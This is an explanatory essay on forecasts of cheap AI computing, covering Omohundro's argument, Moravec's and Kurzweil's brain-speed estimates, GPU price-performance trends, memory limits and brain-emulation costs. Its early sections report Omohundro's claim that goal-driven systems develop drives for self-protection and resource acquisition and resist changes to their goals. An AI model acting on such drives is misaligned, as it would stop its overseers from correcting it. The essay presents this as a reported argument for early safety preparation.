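# When cheap computing power for AI will be widespread, and how system designers can prepare

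## The argument from cheap computing to early preparation

The cost of computing has fallen for more than a century. Since the 1990s, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued from this trend that machines with the processing power of the human brain will become ordinary goods within a few decades, and that the people who design AI systems should learn how such systems behave before then. *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, makes this argument concisely. Omohundro announced the paper on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, next to a shorter article that makes the same case.

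Omohundro starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles every two years. If the law continues to hold, he expects computers as powerful as the brain to be cheap and widespread within a few decades. With that much computing power, the next generation of software would make many decisions itself, whereas most software in 2012 carried out steps that programmers had fixed in advance. Programmers would then have to choose a system's goals and values instead of specifying its behaviour in detail. They would have to do this at the very beginning, because Omohundro expects a system that acts to reach a goal to resist later changes to that goal.

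The hardware forecast is older than Omohundro's paper. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach it in the 2020s. Omohundro cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil for the claim. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023.

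### Units and terms

MIPS was the usual measure of computer speed in the 1990s. AI researchers now use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. No fixed rate converts MIPS into FLOP/s, because an instruction may fetch, compare or move data instead of doing arithmetic. A chip's FLOP/s also depends on the precision of the numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, but newer chips often run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, accounts for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. It uses the peak speed from the maker's specification sheet, but a chip can run well below that speed in real work.

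A forecast that counts only processing speed is incomplete, partly because it ignores memory. A program and its data have to fit into the machine's memory, and the processor sits idle when bandwidth, the rate at which data travel, is too low. Moravec observed that computers have kept to roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS (million instructions per second) throughout their history, which lets a machine run through its whole memory in about a second. The first Macintosh of 1984, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, seemed very fast but could hold only small programs. The last model of the same speed had four megabytes, and its users found it intolerably slow.

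Most large AI models run on AI chips, processors that carry out many operations at the same time. The most common are graphics processors (GPUs), mainly Nvidia's. Others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A chip's price-performance is the computing speed a dollar buys, which Our World in Data measures per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price. Moore's law does not include price, so Omohundro's premise needs the further assumption that chip buyers, and not only chip makers, gain from the extra transistors.

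Epoch AI found that the price-performance of AI chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025 grew by about 49% a year. At a steady 49% a year, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years (ln 2 / ln(1 + 0.49)).

Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs it. Moravec predicted that big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, would do the learning, and that manufacturers would copy the result into any number of modest machines. Cheap hardware then only has to be good enough for inference. Anyone with enough hardware can run their own copy of an open-weight model, which is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, open-weight models trail the leading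 closed ones by less than a year.

### The six steps, and what would make each one fail

1. The price of computing keeps falling. This step fails if chips stop improving, and also if they improve while scarcity or high profit margins keep their prices up. A long past trend is weaker support than it looks: the *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* complains that Kurzweil picked his examples and left out the many technologies that broke the exponential pattern.

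2. Some definite amount of computing is enough. Moravec and Kurzweil both take the brain as their yardstick. Their numbers may be far too low, and Kurzweil himself gives 10^19 calculations per second for a simulation that follows every neuron and connection in detail. The brain may also be the wrong yardstick, if programs can reach the same abilities with much less computing or need much more.

3. The trend and the amount together give a date. The forecaster divides the required amount by what a chosen budget buys today, counts the doublings in the result and multiplies by the doubling time. A twofold error in the amount moves the date by only one doubling time. Kurzweil's two figures for the brain, however, lie a factor of a thousand apart, which is ten doublings, or 17 years at the pace of 2023 to 2025. An error in the doubling time does more harm the further ahead the forecast reaches.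 The budget matters as well, since a buyer with $10 million gets the same power some thirteen doublings before a buyer with $1,000.

4. Plentiful computing leads to systems that make their own decisions. Omohundro expects designers with more computing at their disposal to move from fixed responses to learning, and from learning to deliberation. The step fails if something other than computing holds AI back, or if designers spend the extra power on faster versions of ordinary software.

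5. Such systems behave in ways their designers did not ask for. Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives rise to subgoals such as self-protection and acquiring resources, his "basic drives", unless designers counteract them. His reasoning assumes a system that pursues a goal consistently, and it loses its grip on systems that do not.

6. Designers should therefore prepare early. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, asks for great care in both the design and the deployment of autonomous technology. Early work loses its value if engineers can repair the faults as they appear, or if the systems that arrive look nothing like the ones they prepared for.

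In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) also used estimates of the brain's processing power to predict when comparable hardware would be available, then discussed ways of creating the software.

The oldest dispute in this literature is whether more computing power leads to capable software. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's advisor, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in a published exchange about Moravec's essay (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). Moravec's evidence came from chess, vision and speech recognition, where progress had followed the speed of the machines. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought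 processor speed limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they believed the limit was how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect ability on those problems to keep pace with hardware. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

Kurzweil forecast hardware and software separately. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he said that brain-level hardware would cost $1,000 by around 2020 according to the semiconductor industry's projections, three years earlier than in his book, and that the controversy was now about the algorithms. In Scientific American (2008), he gave 2020 for the hardware and 2029 for most of the software. But AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds that his best-known date, a technological singularity in about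 2045, rests largely on extrapolating hardware and on a guess at how much computing would disrupt society.

Events since then have mostly supported Moravec's view. The amount of computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) attributes progress chiefly to increases in computing, electrical power and data. Hanson's objection still applies to data, because faster chips don't supply anything to learn from.

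Moravec was wrong to expect that AI would not be developed until the computing power became affordable. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available at lower cost. Companies have since paid for much more expensive systems. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the estimated computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that Epoch AI prices at $26,000 to $30,000 each for 2023 to 2025. One trained model can serve a great many users at once, which changes Moravec's cost comparison between a supercomputer and a single person.

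This makes the advice less dependent on the forecast. If prices stopped falling, ordinary homes would not get machines of that class, but a company with enough money could still buy more chips and build the systems Omohundro worried about. Those systems would spread more slowly, but designers would still have little reason to put off preparing for them.

### Three meanings of "cheap"

An AI chip can sell for several times what it costs to make. Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, costs about $6,400 to produce, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory accounts for $2,900 of that, packaging (joining the parts into one unit) for $1,100, and the processor itself for less than 15%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a chip of this generation, TechRadar reported.

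Only part of the difference is profit, since Epoch AI's estimate leaves out research, software and networking, and Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. Still, the gap is wide enough for competition to bring prices down a long way without any technical advance. The breakdown also shows that Moore's law alone would have a limited effect on the cost of making a B200, since even a free processor would reduce it by less than $1,000.

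The price of buying or renting computing can also rise. In late 2026 a Microsoft Xbox cost $600, 33% more than the same model a year before, because AI data centers were competing for the memory chips it uses, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. The console was no faster, so a dollar spent on one bought a quarter less computing. Nebius, which rents out AI chips by the hour, also raised its rate for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Even at the higher rate, a student can rent one for five hours for $22.50. Renting gives many people access to computing they could never afford to buy, but the owner keeps control of the machine.

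The price of a given level of AI capability is a third quantity, and it has fallen much faster than the price of chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. For the leading models, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. If translation follows the benchmarks, a shopkeeper who pays $10 in model fees to have a batch of letters translated would pay $1 to $2 for the same quality a year later. Better chips alone, improving at 49% a year, would lower the bill only to about $6.70. The rest of the saving must come from elsewhere, mainly better software, so the shopkeeper can benefit even in a year when a new laptop costs more.

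These figures hold for a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress in the best systems has come from using more costly models, so the best available system may not get cheaper. For an ability that already exists, a thousandfold fall in price would take 17 years at the recent rate for chips, but three to a little over four years at the rate for a given benchmark score, if either rate lasts that long.

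## How fast the price of computing has fallen

A chip's price-performance is its speed divided by its price. To measure how fast it improves, researchers plot the price-performance of many chips by release date and fit an exponential curve. In 2022, Epoch AI reviewed earlier estimates of how long the price-performance of graphics processors takes to double, and found figures from 1.5 to 4.4 years. After a decade, a dollar buys a hundred times as much computing at the fastest of these rates and less than five times as much at the slowest.

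### What counts as speed and what counts as price

Researchers usually use a chip's peak speed because it is available for nearly every chip and they can compare it across decades. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia states peak speeds at the boost clock, a higher running speed that a chip can hold only for a limited time before overheating.

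The alternative is to time real programs. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) did this for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, using test programs from an industry body called SPEC. It found that a CPU's speed on a single task improved more slowly after about 2005. But the number of tasks a CPU could finish in a given time kept growing at the old pace until about 2015, because makers put several processors on each chip.

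The precision of the numbers can change the result even more. A chip usually runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares the 19 trillion operations per second of the P100 (2016) with the 20,000 trillion of the B200 (2024), a thousandfold gain in eight years. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from a shortcut that works only when half of the numbers, in a fixed pattern, are zero. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to the comparison because numbers can't keep getting shorter, so the gain from shortening them has to end.

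Studies also differ in what they price. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), covers whole computers. One of its examples is a Dell computer that cost $809 in late 2005 and contained a $218 Intel processor. Most of the buyer's money went on the disk, the case, the software and other parts whose prices probably fell more slowly. Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip or the module that carries it.

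A chip's purchase price leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Rent covers all of these plus the owner's profit, and it can rise even when the chip has not changed. Leaving out electricity probably doesn't distort the long-run trend much, because chips' energy efficiency has also improved quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit operations per watt for Nvidia's fastest chip of each year grew by 55% a year, faster than operations per dollar.

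Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. The rate of 49% a year that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025 drops to 45% in unadjusted dollars. Our World in Data adjusts using US consumer prices because it found no comprehensive price index for AI goods. Its adjusted figures therefore show how the price of computing has changed relative to consumer goods and services in general.

Some authors report how fast the price of computing falls, and others report how fast price-performance (the amount of computing a dollar buys) grows. These percentages differ even when they describe the same change. Martin Baily and colleagues, whom Del Sozzo and colleagues cite, estimate that the cost of GPU computing falls by about 24% a year. After one year, a buyer pays 76 cents for what used to cost a dollar, so a dollar buys about 32% more.

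### From clerks to personal computers

Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the computers of 2006. One unit on his scale is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He rated early machines by how fast they added, computers up to about 1975 by a formula that includes memory and input, and later ones by benchmark programs. Combining different tests could introduce a large error over a trillionfold increase, so he checked the result. A colleague, Ray Fair, timed a Dell computer doing 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as the person, compared with 410 billion on the combined scale.

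His price is the cost of owning and running a machine. Each year he charges 10% of its value for interest and 10% for depreciation, spreads the sum over 2,000 hours of use and adds operating costs. A new $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 in its first year, or ten cents an hour, before electricity. Because the percentages stay the same, the cost before operating expenses falls at about the same rate as purchase prices.

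By this measure, a computation in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it cost in 1850. Nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the study, estimates a gain of perhaps tenfold over the century before the war. As late as 1946, a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five contests.

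The series has a statistical break around 1944. Nordhaus gives the later rates in logarithmic form, and these are lower than the equivalent ordinary percentages when growth is fast. His figure of 74.3% a year for the decade after 1985 means a dollar bought e^0.743, or 2.1, times as much computing each year as the year before. The same conversion gives the following rates for the other decades.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
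|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) used 150 machines to plot the MIPS that $1,000 would buy from 1900 to 1997. The speed of calculation rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he put the doubling time at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by 1997. He concluded that the growth was faster than exponential.

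Moravec and Nordhaus disagree most about the years before World War II. Moravec estimates a thousandfold gain in four decades, and Nordhaus perhaps a tenfold gain in a century, though he warns that estimates for that period may contain large errors. Postwar records are better, and they do not support a steady acceleration. In Nordhaus's series, progress slowed for forty years, sped up sharply after 1985 and then slowed a little again. He could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

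Both men found that computing power per dollar doubled about once a year in the 1990s. That pace did not last for CPUs. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power use, a pattern called Dennard scaling. When it ended, heat stopped them from raising clock speeds much further. Coyle and Hampton found that CPU performance has risen about a hundredfold since 2000, or doubled about every three and a half years. They conclude that the cost of computing has kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Their test results come mostly from servers and their prices cover only processors, so their rates are not directly comparable with Nordhaus's, which are for whole computers.

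### Graphics processors since 2006

By then, AI developers had moved much of their work to GPUs, which need a separate price series. In 2022 Epoch AI merged two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. The list leaves out older models because programmers could not use them for general computing. Price-performance, measured by peak speed on 32-bit numbers, doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

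Most of those GPUs went into gaming computers and workstations. Epoch AI searched 75 papers on milestone models for the GPUs that mattered for AI and identified 42, of which 26 were in its data. The price-performance of those 26 doubled every 2.07 years. With so few chips, the uncertainty interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference from the full set could be chance. Laboratories could also have spent more on top-end chips over time, which would make the chips they used improve faster than chips in general. Epoch AI therefore preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two years or above three implausible.

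The best price-performance available among GPUs each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. A forecast based on these GPUs therefore gives a later date for cheap computing than one based on the average GPU.

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT studied 102 GPUs that Nvidia made for data centers between 2007 and 2025. They argue that these are the chips most firms use for AI, and that a broader list gives too much weight to devices that few people buy. They also treat a chip's general-purpose circuits and its tensor cores (circuits specialized for the matrix arithmetic in AI models) as one resource, because the two compete for space on the chip. Epoch AI tracked them separately in its earlier studies of AI hardware.

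Estimates of the rate depend heavily on how tensor cores are treated. For 16-bit numbers, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that operations per dollar grew by 41% a year, against 30% in Epoch AI's data. For 32-bit numbers the two groups nearly agree, at 31% and 30%. Del Sozzo's rates are in unadjusted dollars, so adjusting for inflation would raise them somewhat. The dataset's main weakness is its prices. Large customers negotiate their own deals and Nvidia rarely publishes a list price, so the per-dollar analysis leaves out a third of the chips.

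| Study and measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, best price-performance each month, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
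| Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, average AI chip purchase, bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

### What buyers of AI chips got from 2023 to 2025

A list of chips treats a model that sold a thousand units like one that sold a million. In its 2026 series, Epoch AI corrects for this by adding up everything that buyers got in a quarter and dividing by everything they paid:

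performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

The sums cover 24 types of chip. Performance is measured in bit-operations per second (peak speed times bits per number), so doing twice as many operations per second on numbers with half as many bits counts as the same performance.

An H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, for example, performs about 38 billion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for each dollar. This estimate starts from Epoch AI's rating of Google's TPU v6e at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, which is 5.88 times the H100's figure. The H100's figure is therefore about 6.1 × 10^11, or about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second for the whole chip. Dividing by 16 gives about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and dividing that by the price gives the figure per dollar.

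In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on the chips in the series. More than half of that went on Nvidia's GB300, which gives 2.33 times as much computing power per dollar as the H100. The average over all purchases that quarter was close to the GB300's value, at 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, up from 5.6 × 10^11 in the first quarter of 2023.

Epoch AI estimated the 49% a year by fitting a curve through all twelve quarters, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Three years with one such change is a short period from which to estimate a trend.

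Little of the gain came from price cuts on existing chips. After inflation, a company that kept buying H100s got only 25% more computing per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. Computing per dollar also depended on the buyer's location. The H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export to China under American restrictions, gave about a third as much per dollar as the H100.

The choice of number length still affects the result, even though the unit is meant to prevent this. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100. The P100 performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 3 × 10^14 bit-operations, so the GB300 must perform about 6 × 10^16. The closely related B300 comes near that figure only with 4-bit numbers, at 5.6 × 10^16, according to the specifications in Del Sozzo and colleagues. With 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, it reaches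 3.6 × 10^16. Epoch AI therefore seems to have used the 4-bit speed, and a buyer whose model needs longer numbers gets about a third less performance than the series suggests.

That loss of a third changes the doubling time. On Epoch AI's figures, price-performance rose 37-fold in about nine years from the P100 to the GB300, doubling every 1.7 years. If the GB300 loses as much as the B300 does with longer numbers, the gain is about 24-fold and the doubling time is two years. That is much closer to the 2.07 years that Epoch AI found in 2022 for machine-learning GPUs, so there is less reason to think that progress has sped up.

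Google's and Amazon's chips have much higher price-performance than Nvidia's in Epoch AI's series. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.38, on a scale where Nvidia's H100 is 1 and its GB200 is 1.76. Much of this advantage comes from the prices Epoch AI uses. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so its prices include its profit. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, and Epoch AI counts only what they pay their manufacturing partners. If Nvidia's B200 were priced at its production cost, its price-performance would be about five times as high, more than enough to close the gap.

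Outside customers mostly rent these chips through Google's and Amazon's cloud services, at prices that include a margin the series leaves out. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs directly, but those sales are not yet in the data. Nvidia's prices are the better guide to when computing will become cheap for everyone, because buyers outside the big cloud companies have to pay them. But Google's and Amazon's costs show how much cheaper AI computing already is for companies that design their own chips.

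### Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic

These rates cover only arithmetic, but memory and bandwidth also limit what a chip can do. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic speed on Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.43 years between 2007 and 2025, while memory size doubled every 3.3 years and bandwidth every 3.4 years.

These differences add up over 18 years. Nvidia's C870 of 2007 had 1.5 gigabytes of memory and could fetch 76.8 gigabytes per second. The top chips of 2025 reach 270 gigabytes and 7,700 gigabytes per second. That is 180 times the memory and 100 times the bandwidth, but their peak arithmetic speed is more than 6,000 times as high. The C870 could do four or five operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, while a top chip of 2025 can do nearly 300. A program that does fewer operations than that per byte leaves the arithmetic circuits idle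 part of the time. The steady ratio of memory to speed that Moravec observed in ordinary computers has not held for AI chips.

A large language model serving one person is a program of this kind. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stores each as a 16-bit number and uses all of them for every word it produces. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes. A top chip can read 7,700 gigabytes per second from memory, so it needs 18 milliseconds to read the parameters once and can produce at most about 55 words per second. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per word. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would produce words no faster.

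A data center can avoid much of this waste. When a few hundred people use the same model at once, the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all their conversations, as long as it has enough memory to hold them. When someone runs the model at home, the chip reads the parameters for only one conversation. Peak price-performance is therefore a better guide to what a large company pays for each answer than to what a private owner pays.

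The gap between arithmetic and memory is even wider per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size per dollar of a chip's price grew by only 9% a year, and bandwidth per dollar by 7.8%. After ten years at these rates, a dollar would buy about 30 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but little more than twice as much memory or bandwidth. These figures use the price of the whole chip, so they do not track the price of memory itself, and individual chips vary widely around the trend.

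Growth has been slow partly because better memory has cost more. In 2016 Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to the processor and has a very wide connection to it. The new chips could fetch more than twice as much data per second as the best of the previous generation, but their higher prices cancelled most of the gain per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the current shortage of memory chips to widen the gap between memory and arithmetic further.

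Storing each parameter in fewer bits helps more here than faster arithmetic does. With 4-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes instead of 140, so the chip can read it four times as fast. The model may lose some accuracy, and its developer can't repeat the saving many times because only four bits are left.

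## How much computing is enough

To predict when enough computing for AI will be affordable, a forecaster has to decide how much is enough. Most forecasters have based the amount on the human brain, because it is the one system we know can do everything a person does. Researchers have to estimate the brain's speed from indirect evidence. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists earlier estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. Much of the disagreement is over whether a computer would have to copy the work the brain does or the cells that do it.

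### Scaling up from parts of the brain

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs do similar work. The retina sends its results to the brain through the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibers. Each fiber reports on one small patch of the image and signals either an edge, where brightness changes from one point to the next, or motion, where it changes over time. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten such images per second and that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion:

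1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, a computer needs 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, to match it. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted this to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to computers rated in both MIPS and FLOP/s. The conversion is rough because the ratio of FLOP/s to MIPS varied at least a hundredfold among those computers.

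The factor of 100,000 is open to question. Moravec counts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would multiply the retina's 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000, giving the brain a million MIPS. Moravec also used a smaller factor in *The Age of Robots* (1993), which put the retina at the same billion computations per second but the brain at only ten trillion, a tenth of his figure five years later.

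His figure for the retina itself depends on how closely a program has to imitate it. He allows each fiber of the optic nerve 1,000 instructions per second. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed this literature for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith mentions neural networks that predict the firing of single retinal cells and need roughly 10 million FLOP/s or more per cell. Such a network reproduces a cell's signals far more closely than a robot needs in order to find the edge of a table.

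Moravec was aware of the difference. His total allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a cell that can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec checked his result against chess. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody has measured that efficiency. If it were one thousandth, the same calculation would put the brain at 3 billion MIPS.

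For memory, Moravec counted 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and allowed one byte for each. The total, 100 terabytes, fits the ratio of one megabyte per MIPS that he had found in ordinary computers. A byte is probably more than enough to store the strength of a connection, since the estimates Carlsmith cites mostly lie between a quarter of a bit and five bits. But a program that copies the brain's wiring also has to record which neurons each synapse connects, and Moravec's figure does not include that.

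Kurzweil reached his estimate of 10^16 calculations per second in a similar way. Work on how people locate sounds led him to 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, used 10^8 calculations per second, which scales to 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. He chose 10^16, higher than both estimates, to be safe.

### Counting the signals between neurons

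For a more detailed simulation of the brain, Kurzweil estimated the number of signals that pass between neurons. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in all. A connection needs about five milliseconds to reset, so it can carry at most 200 signals per second, or about 10^16 per second across the whole brain. He allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal to cover interactions in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its input. This gave his much higher figure of 10^19 calculations per second.

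The weak point of this count is the rate of 200 signals per second, because real neurons are silent most of the time. Carlsmith cites recordings from living brains in which neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second. Energy sets a limit as well: according to one study he relies on, an average of 1.8 pulses per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He therefore assumes 0.1 to 1 signal per second at each synapse:

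(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signal per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per signal) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low figure of one FLOP per signal is based on modeling a synapse as a simple addition. Each signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. The high figure of 100 leaves room for effects left out of this model, such as the gradual rise and fall of a signal over several milliseconds.

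A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. If it applies the simple rule from artificial neural networks to 10^11 neurons 100 times per second, it needs about 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which imitates many of the firing patterns of real neurons, needs about 10^15 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, needs about 10^17 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith thinks this is more detail than the task requires.

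One result suggests a much higher figure. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network needs about 10^7 FLOP for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. That is enough computing to copy the simulated cell very closely, but a smaller network might be enough, and nobody knows how closely each neuron must be copied for the whole brain to work.

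Learning adds to the total computing needed, because experience changes the strength of synapses. New neurons and synapses grow so rarely that modeling their growth should take little computing. Modeling fast changes in existing synapses could take more, and neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns.

### Simulating the parts

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to emulate a brain. An emulation starts from a detailed scan of a particular brain and reproduces its internal workings, so that it behaves essentially like the original. They listed levels of detail from large functional modules down to quantum physics. At an Oxford workshop in 2007, they informally asked participants which level an emulation would need. Most chose one of three: spiking neurons, electrophysiology (the currents and voltages inside cells) or the metabolome (the concentrations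 of chemicals inside cells). The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for these three levels, with a coarser and a finer level for comparison.

| Level of detail | Items to update | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 | 50 terabytes |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 terabytes |
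| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments of cells | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 terabytes |
| Metabolome | 10^18 chemical concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 1 million terabytes |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 terabytes |

The figure for spiking neurons seems to contain a slip, as Carlsmith noticed. Its three inputs multiply to 10^19, not 10^18.

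The same inputs explain why an emulation of spiking neurons appears to need so much more computing power than Carlsmith estimates for the same kind of signal. His lowest assumptions give 10^13 FLOP/s, a millionth of the emulation's 10^19. The number of synapses and the work per update each account for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 10,000 comes from how often the updates happen. Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection 1,000 times per second, whether or not a signal arrives, while Carlsmith counts only the signals and assumes as few as one every ten seconds. Skipping the idle connections saves nearly all of the work, if nothing important happens in them between signals.

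The finer levels take more computation because the computer simulates the mechanisms that produce each signal. For example, a computer can multiply two numbers with a single FLOP, but to simulate a pocket calculator's circuits doing the same multiplication, it must work out the state of thousands of transistors many times over. A programmer can replace that simulation with the single FLOP only if they know that the circuits multiply.

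For most of the brain, neuroscientists do not have that knowledge. An emulation is supposed to do without it by copying the parts so faithfully that the right behavior follows. This works only if the details below some level don't matter, just as the paths of single electrons don't affect how a computer program runs. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and treat it as an assumption that still has to be tested. Turbulent fluids, for example, have no scale separation, because small movements keep affecting large ones.

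### How far the estimates can be trusted

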